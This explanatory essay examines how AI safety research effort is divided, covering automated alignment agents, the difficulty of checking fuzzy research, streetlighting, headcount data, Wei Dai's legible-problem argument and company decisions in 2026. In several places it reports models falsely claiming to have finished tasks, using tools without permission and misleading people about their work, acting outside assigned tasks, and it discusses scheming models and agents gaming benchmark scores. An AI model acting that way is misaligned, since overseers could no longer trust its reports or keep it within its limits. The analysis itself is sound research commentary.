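In a final trial, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. This result looks much more promising for production than the April trial. But the agent was trying to raise the model's Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the gains would last through extensive further training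 on other tasks.

The revised paper's title drops "Reliably" and limits its claim to "Well-characterized" failures. The first version said that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". The revision says that benchmarks or evaluations chosen in advance decide this, which is more accurate because fallible humans choose the benchmarks.

### What remains hard to check

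*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, AISI, May 2026) argues that agents could produce convincing but wrong evidence of safety even if they aren't trying to sabotage the research. It distinguishes crisp tasks, whose results experts can check and agree on, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success. Raising PGR is a crisp task, but judging what a PGR of 0.97 implies about people supervising superhuman AI is a fuzzy one.

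Some fuzzy tasks cause little trouble. Most people can't write exact rules for recognising a bus in a photograph, but they can easily tell whether an answer is right. Bowkis and colleagues worry about tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. If people train agents on such tasks by approving or rejecting their work, the agents will learn to make the mistakes that people approve.

They expect agents to take over the crisp work first, while people choose the targets and decide what the results mean. Later, agents would also invent measures like PGR and make the case that the next model is safe. People would then be like a funder reading its grantees' reports. In most sciences, further experiments would eventually expose a mistake, but an AI company might release a dangerous model before anyone found the mistake.

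Combining evidence is hard even if every study is sound. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its next model is scheming, or secretly pursuing its own aim. Ten studies find no sign of this. Each study would miss a scheming model 30% of the time, and none would wrongly identify a model as scheming. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten would miss a scheming model is 0.3¹⁰, and the probability that this model is scheming falls to about 1 in 680,000.

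Suppose all ten studies rely on the same theory of how models behave. The theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, all ten will miss a scheming model. The probability of scheming is then about 1 in 41, and another 90 studies based on the same theory would hardly change that. A developer who overlooked the shared assumption would be far too confident that the model was not scheming, even though no individual study contained an error.

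Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse among agents with the same training. The August experiment gives this some support. In one test on jailbreaks, five agents started from five different human ideas, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts. By the second half of the run, the attempts were about as uniform as if 92% had used one family of methods and 8% another. Losing this variety didn't hurt the score, and teams without human ideas scored slightly higher. An agent working toward a score therefore had no reason to preserve the variety that someone combining evidence would want.

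The argument is still mostly reasoning about future systems. Bowkis and colleagues cite current failures, such as GPT-5.5 falsely reporting that it had finished an impossible coding task in 29% of samples, but they accept that people can catch many such errors fairly easily. They do not measure whether agents' research errors are harder to find than people's. In April, Wen and colleagues said they could understand and verify the agents' ideas in far less time than it would have taken to come up with them.

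### Whether agents free people for harder questions

Wen and colleagues hope that agents will do well-specified work so that people can spend their time on "the vaguer, riskier bets that most need human judgment". If pressure for quick results keeps researchers on measurable problems, this division of work could relieve that pressure. Agents would produce measurable results for funders, so a researcher could spend a year studying how models form goals.

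Whether this happens depends on whether agents replace a researcher's hours or make them more productive. The researcher with 10 months to divide between measured and unmeasured work spent 3.1 months on measured work without a bonus for visible output. If agents do all the measured work without her, she can spend all 10 months on unmeasured work.

But suppose she has to supervise the agents, and each month of supervision produces four months' worth of measured work. The safety value of her work is then 2√(4m) + 3√u, or 4√m + 3√u, and her best choice is to spend 6.4 months on measured work. With the large bonus, she would spend 9.4 months on it. In both cases, the total safety value would be higher than before if the measured work is really worth what the formula assumes. But she would have less time for the hard question, because the agents had made measured work so productive.

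Wen and colleagues expect the main difficulty to shift from finding ideas to designing good evaluations. That shift seems closer to the second case, since people would still spend their time on measurement. Designing evaluations might be a better use of their time than tuning methods by hand, but it differs from working on a question that has no measure.

Anthropic also hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could train agents to judge fuzzy work themselves, such as the planning of a research project. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people can't confirm that training on an easier task has carried over to a harder one unless they can judge the harder one or have a very good theory of how training generalises. A theorist who wants agents to continue her unfinished agenda would face the same problem.

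### Tests that could settle the disagreement

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on fuzzy questions whose answers somebody already knows:

- Agents could receive the notes and code from a research project that finished after their training data ends, and try to continue it as well as people did.
- They could forecast groups of related events, which would test whether they can combine correlated evidence.
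- Non-experts could use agents to answer questions that are hard for them but that experts can check.
- One team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, also with agents' help, tries to find them.

Convincing but wrong research would be less of a concern if agents reached sound conclusions and reviewers found most of the hidden errors. If reviewers often accepted false conclusions, a higher PGR would do little to reduce that concern, even if the agents saved many hours of work.

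Anthropic could run a simpler test with the methods it already has. Before trying a high-scoring method on a new dataset, researchers and agents could each predict whether it will work there. In April, one idea succeeded on coding and one failed, and two results are far too few to measure anyone's judgement. Several dozen predictions would show much better whether people or agents can tell which high-scoring methods will work on new data.

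None of this would show whether agents free people for riskier questions. A company could test that by giving agents to randomly chosen teams a year before the others and comparing how much time the two groups spend on problems without a score. Neither Anthropic study made such a comparison. If the teams with agents mostly ran more benchmarks, the agents would not have freed people for riskier questions, even if every benchmark result was correct.

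## What funders and company leaders can see, and where effort goes

In December 2024, John Wentworth opened *The Field of AI Alignment* with the parable of a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because "this is where the light is". Wentworth thinks most people in AI safety are doing the same, working on problems because they are easy while the problems that could decide humanity's survival go unsolved.

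### Alice, Bob and Carol

Wentworth's main explanation applies even if everyone is hard-working and honest. Two new graduates, Alice and Bob, each get a short grant or join a programme such as MATS. Alice works on how to get a model to reveal what it knows. After a few months she understands why this is so hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, in which AIs argue against each other to help a person judge who is right. He gets some small results, feels he is making progress, and carries on. His funders keep supporting him because they can see his results but can't easily tell whether they matter.

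Differences in who stays in the field can add up quickly. Suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between hard and easy problems. In each funding round, 80% of those on easy problems can show enough progress to stay, but only 20% of those on hard problems can. After two rounds, 32 people are left on easy problems and 2 on hard ones, so 94% of the field works on easy problems even though nobody switched to them. If 60% of those on hard problems stayed each round, 18 would be left, and the easy share would be 64%. Funders could work out the real percentages from their records.

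Wentworth doesn't think selection explains everything. His third character, Carol, works on the same problem as Alice and notices that a capable AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She wonders for a moment whether she could do without reliable sensors, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to an easier version of the problem. He calls this "flinching away". She finds a justification only afterwards, such as the idea that the easier version is a useful step.

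The two explanations call for different remedies. A funder who believed the first could renew Alice's grant for explaining so well why the problem was hard. That wouldn't help Carol, who might flinch from the hard problems even with ten years of guaranteed funding. Wentworth wants the field to recruit people with about the ability of a physics postdoc, because in his experience they often see a way into the hard problems. He also wants them to form a mostly separate community.

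A later reviewer of the essay argued that much of this "streetlighting" is a sensible choice of tractable problems. Mathematicians often solve a simplified version of a problem first, and at the time this looks just like Carol's retreat. The difference is whether she later returns to the full problem. Wentworth expects people who flinch to meet every objection with a new rationalisation, but a researcher with good reasons would also keep defending them, so you can't tell from Carol's arguments which kind of person she is. The reviewer also thought Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows. If many of them already have the training he is looking for, recruiting more people with that training may not change much.

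The same review repeats a point by Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, but a few people do good work anyway. If so, the share of researchers working on easier problems matters less than whether anyone capable is working on the harder ones. But Wentworth's selection story is partly about losing those capable people, since Alice judged her problem correctly and left.

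Wentworth says he assumes that streetlighting has won, and he refers readers who disagree to other posts. He also grants that, under his selection model, the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. His essay explains how a field could drift toward easy problems, but it does not establish whether AI safety research has drifted too far.

### Where researchers work

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts about 800 papers, posts and other links into research areas and estimates how many people work full time on many of them. By far the largest is what it calls iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model repeatedly according to what it produces. The review puts this at more than 500 people "in some sense", mostly on the teams at AI companies that finish training a model after it has learned from its main body of text. Some of the other areas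 are:

| Area | What researchers do | Full-time researchers | Papers and posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Attack current models to see how they fail | 100 or more | 57 |
| Capability evaluations | Test what models can do | 100 or more | 34 |
| Reverse engineering | Work out what the parts of a model do | 100–200 | 33 |
| Sparse coding | Split a model's activations into features | 50–100 | 44 |
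| Asymptotic guarantees | Prove that a safety method would work with enough resources | 5–10 | 4 |
| Natural abstractions | Develop a theory of how minds form concepts and translate between them | 1–10 | 10 |
| Tiling agents | Study how an AI could modify itself and keep its goals | 1–10 | 4 |
| Learning-Theoretic Agenda | Build a mathematical theory of agents and their alignment | 3 | 6 |

The staff estimates available for eight theoretical areas total 14 to 73 people, while those for the twelve evaluation areas total at least 360. Even on the highest estimate for theory, evaluation has about five times as many people. Theory accounts for about 8% of the papers and posts, and evaluation for about 24%.

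This is roughly what Wentworth's selection model predicts, but other explanations predict it too. Most of the 500 people working on iterative alignment are at companies that need their models to follow instructions before anyone will buy them. These companies would hire them even if funders had never asked newcomers for tangible results. Some of the large areas also fit Wentworth's model badly. Reverse engineering is slow, and people have spent years on it without producing a product, yet it has more staff than all the theoretical areas combined. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes a newer area as aiming for "immediate, measurable impact", but that area has only 30 to 60 people.

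The figures are also rough. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry, and a person can appear in several areas, so the totals count some people more than once. The headcount in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* is similarly rough. Its author explains in the comments that he guessed what fraction of each non-technical organisation's staff worked on AI safety.

The data probably miss the people Wentworth is worried about, which is a more serious problem. According to the review's *Methodology* page, its makers tried to include early work that is hard to explain, but mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning things people can already write a paper about. Alice spent several months on her problem and published nothing, so she wouldn't appear. Even if half of all researchers were stuck on hard problems and publishing nothing, a count of papers would make the field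 seem to have drifted toward publishable ones.

Training programmes have the same blind spot. A high share of Anthropic's fellows produce papers, but that figure doesn't show how many began with a harder question and dropped it in the second month because they needed something to submit. A programme could find out fairly easily by asking fellows at the start what they would work on if they had three years, then comparing their answers with what they produced.

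### What companies publish

AI companies put a small share of their staff on safety teams. Arb Research's estimates for five leading developers range from under 1% to under 5%. It listed 21 safety outputs from Anthropic in a year, 14 from Google DeepMind, 13 from OpenAI, 6 from Meta and none from xAI.

Much of the safety work OpenAI publishes now appears in its system cards, documents of around 60 pages released with its models. This ties the work to release dates, and a question that takes three years to answer doesn't fit easily into a document about a model due next month. But OpenAI has also published work on monitoring a model's reasoning and on training models not to scheme, and Google DeepMind has published its own negative results on sparse autoencoders and a paper about why deception detectors are so hard to evaluate. A company that wanted only rising scores would have had little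 reason to publish the last two.

Leaders may also have less control over research than outsiders assume. The review quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that he can rarely get anyone to work on anything, because "they're going to work on what they're going to work on". He may be exaggerating, and a leader can still decide whom to hire and which projects get computing power. But if he is even partly right, many researchers work on measurable problems partly because they enjoy them.

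In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers from major conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics and safety. Using keywords and a language model, they found 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 were purely about safety, which is under 3% of all the papers collected. The amount of safety research may matter more than its division between benchmarks and theory, since doubling the number of theorists would still leave very few. But Roytburg and Miller left out preprints and blog posts, where a lot of the theory appears.

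### Who pays for theory

Some funders pay for work that won't produce a score. The Learning-Theoretic Agenda has three full-time people and four listed funders: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and two British government bodies, ARIA and the AI Security Institute. The AI Security Institute also funds the work on asymptotic guarantees. So few people work on theory that one government fund could noticeably change the field's size. If only a quarter of the 60 grantees in the Institute's Alignment Project worked on theory, that would be 15 projects, about as many as the lowest estimate of how many people work in the eight theoretical areas.

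The review names no funder for tiling agents, natural abstractions or agent foundations, although it may have missed one. It also doesn't total public funding, so readers can't use it to compare funding for theory with funding for benchmarks. Unlike the biomedical studies of long grants, none of these records follows the same researchers under different funding terms.

### No agreed way to divide the work

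Even complete records wouldn't settle whether researchers are neglecting important problems, because people disagree about how many should work on each. Five evaluators for every theorist could be too many, or about right if testing each new model takes a lot of labour while a theory mostly needs a few people with a good idea.

People can draw opposite conclusions from the same data. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) matches research areas to one list of core alignment problems. It finds 24 that address the difficulty of specifying human values, but only 6 that address the tendency of an AI with goals to resist correction. Someone who thinks the second problem is harder will see neglect, while someone who expects companies to train that tendency away will think six is plenty. The list is labeled "noncanonical", and each research area counts once, whether one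 person works in it or a hundred.

Roytburg and Miller describe a deeper disagreement. Many AI ethics researchers think the focus on future catastrophe takes money and attention from people whom biased or careless systems are already harming. Some engineers answer that calls for justice are too vague to build into a model. In this dispute, the researchers concerned with present harms are the ones whose goals are hard to measure, and they accuse alignment theorists, among others, of distracting the field.

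International lists of priorities help only a little in deciding how to divide funding. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both risk assessment and the design of trustworthy systems, but two governments could accept every item on such a list and still disagree about whether to spend half their money or a tenth of it on risk assessment.

### Problems that leaders can't see

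Wentworth adds that company leaders may select ideas as well as people. In his story, the head of an AI company meets two safety thinkers. One believes alignment is very hard and can't be done in a race. The other has views that, "if you squint just right", could allow a race in some circumstances, so the company adopts a version of them. The company's head may be sincerely concerned and still favour the advice that lets him continue.

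Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, from November 2025, also depends on what leaders notice, but he thinks it could make good safety research harmful. His argument runs as follows:

1. Company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to allow the release of an AI while it has a safety problem that they can see and understand. Dai calls such a problem legible.
2. When researchers solve a legible problem, they remove a reason to wait, so very powerful AI arrives sooner.
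3. Other problems are illegible. They are obscure, or they fall into a blind spot, so leaders will probably release the AI even if nobody has solved them.
4. Solving legible problems therefore leaves less time for the illegible ones, and its expected value for preventing an existential catastrophe is low or even negative.
5. Making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution.

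Dai's examples of legible problems include a model that says it wants to cause human extinction, or one that helps terrorists build a biological weapon. He was reluctant to give examples of illegible problems because he thought most readers would probably dismiss them or fail to understand them. But he soon listed some in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*. One is that human morality may partly be a product of competition for status, so an AI that faithfully amplified people's moral views could produce something frightening. Another is that the power AI gives people might corrupt their values.

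A commenter suggested that people could put off many of these philosophical questions until they had built an AI that accepted correction, but recognised that somebody would still have to decide when and how to correct it. Others objected that work on visible problems can help researchers solve later ones. Dai summarises one such argument from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, that researchers may have to learn to align today's models before they can work on aligning much more capable ones. Wentworth was more critical of work on visible problems than Dai. He worried less about false confidence than about solutions to visible problems that make the hidden ones worse, and gave training from human feedback as his main example.

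One reader said Dai's argument had slightly reduced how much he cared about protecting people from AI-assisted chemical, biological and nuclear threats, which is a loss if Dai is wrong.

### Whether leaders will wait

The most common objection in the replies was to the first premise. One commenter pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's Grok model called itself "MechaHitler". Another thought that competition would lead companies to release a system even after someone had clearly shown them a 20% chance of catastrophe.

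An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose an AI is safe to release only if researchers have solved two problems, one visible and one hidden. They will solve the visible problem by the end of year 4, or by the end of year 3 if more people work on it. They have a 10% chance of solving the hidden problem each year. Leaders either wait until they can see no unsolved problems, or release the AI at the end of year 3 regardless.

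| Extra effort | Chance of a safe release if leaders wait | Chance if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 0% |
| Solve the visible problem a year sooner | 27% | 27% |
| Make the hidden problem visible | 100% | 0% |

If leaders are certain to wait, solving the visible problem sooner does harm, as Dai says, because it takes away a year in which someone might have solved the hidden one. But if the chance that they will wait is below about 79%, solving the visible problem is better than doing nothing.

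The objection also weakens Dai's own proposal. Leaders who ignore the problems they can see won't stop for one more, so making the hidden problem visible is the best choice only if the chance that they will wait is above 27%. That threshold assumes they would wait forever. If they would wait only until the end of year 6, the 100% in the table falls to 47%, and the threshold rises to about 58%. But the example leaves out one benefit of visibility, which is that more researchers might start working on the problem.

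Between these thresholds, both kinds of work are useful. Dai's claim that making problems visible is most valuable is therefore easier to defend than his claim that solving visible problems may be harmful. When a commenter argued that many visible problems don't delay releases, Dai replied that his argument could apply only to those that do. That restriction is sensible, but applying it requires finding out which problems delay releases.

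### Legible and measurable problems

A problem can be legible to decision-makers without being measurable. If a chatbot tells a customer that humanity should die out, the head of the company will understand the problem without a benchmark. Conversely, the loss that a sparse autoencoder recovers is easy to measure, but few politicians would know how to use the number.

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building, by January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks. The method had to match the combined efforts of everyone in the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, and it had to work on the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company reached the goal on October 6, almost three months early. A manager can understand this goal and an outsider could in principle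 check the comparison, so it suits a public plan with a deadline. It would be much harder to promise that, by a given date, researchers will understand how models form goals.

Measuring a hidden problem often makes it legible to leaders. An executive could easily have ignored a theoretical warning about models that recognise tests, but it is hard to ignore that Claude Sonnet 4.5's misalignment rate rose when researchers partly suppressed its awareness of being tested. Dai's argument therefore gives researchers a reason to measure problems that leaders are currently missing, and it counts most strongly against building yet another benchmark for a problem that everyone already worries about.

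### Decisions in 2026

In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that OpenAI had designed the model to work more independently and to persist when something blocked it. In tests it sometimes tried to use a tool or service without proper permission, and it was more likely to mislead people about what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model didn't meet the company's standard for staying within its limits.

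This is good evidence for Dai's first premise. Any manager can see what is wrong with an assistant that uses things without permission and then gives a false account of its work. OpenAI dropped a planned release because of this behavior, which is the kind of outcome that defenders of tests with measurable results hope for.

However, OpenAI doesn't seem to wait until it has fully solved a problem. It had already released GPT-6 Astra, which sometimes acted outside its assigned task in simulated cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute. That model respected more restrictions overall than GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra got worse on some measures. OpenAI may therefore tolerate a visible problem as long as it is shrinking. It also may not have abandoned the new model. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, expected a delay, and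 Origo says OpenAI may train the underlying model further. Researchers who fix the faults that the tests found will bring its successor's release closer, as Dai's second premise predicts. Whether an earlier release is bad depends on which faults the tests missed.

Anthropic's record is mixed on whether leaders will wait. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. The change supports those who doubt leaders will wait, because a company can see a problem and still decide that stopping alone would only help its rivals.

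But on November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company also delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained AI to research future models. Amodei said that no particular safety or security risk had prompted the delay.

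Dai's argument doesn't predict that last detail, since the leaders it describes wait only for problems they can see. The detail fits better with the end of *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize*, where Dai was losing hope that he could explain every hidden problem to the people in charge and thought it might be more effective to convince them that such problems probably exist. A leader who believed this would allow extra time even when the tests looked fine. Amodei may have had other reasons, though. AI models had broken into other companies' systems during tests that year, so the general danger was already very visible.

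The pause also cost Anthropic less than one might expect. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose on the news, less than two weeks after it had gone public. One day of trading is weak evidence about what investors will accept, and they might react differently to a year-long delay. Amodei wrote of "costly delays", and has also said that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't.

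Anthropic is using the extra time to move dozens of employees into safety, security and alignment, and more than 100 others will follow, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*. That is more people than the highest estimate for the eight theoretical areas. But some of the work is on computing systems that would make a model harder to steal, which is engineering with a clear endpoint. Amodei says he will extend the delay if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January. People who have six weeks to show enough progress will probably choose tasks they can finish in that time.

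EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic intends to write a policy on how fast AI development should proceed, in addition to its rules about releasing dangerous models. If that policy slows development only when a test finds something wrong, it won't address Dai's hidden problems. A minimum interval between models would give researchers some time to look for those problems, even if no test had found anything wrong.
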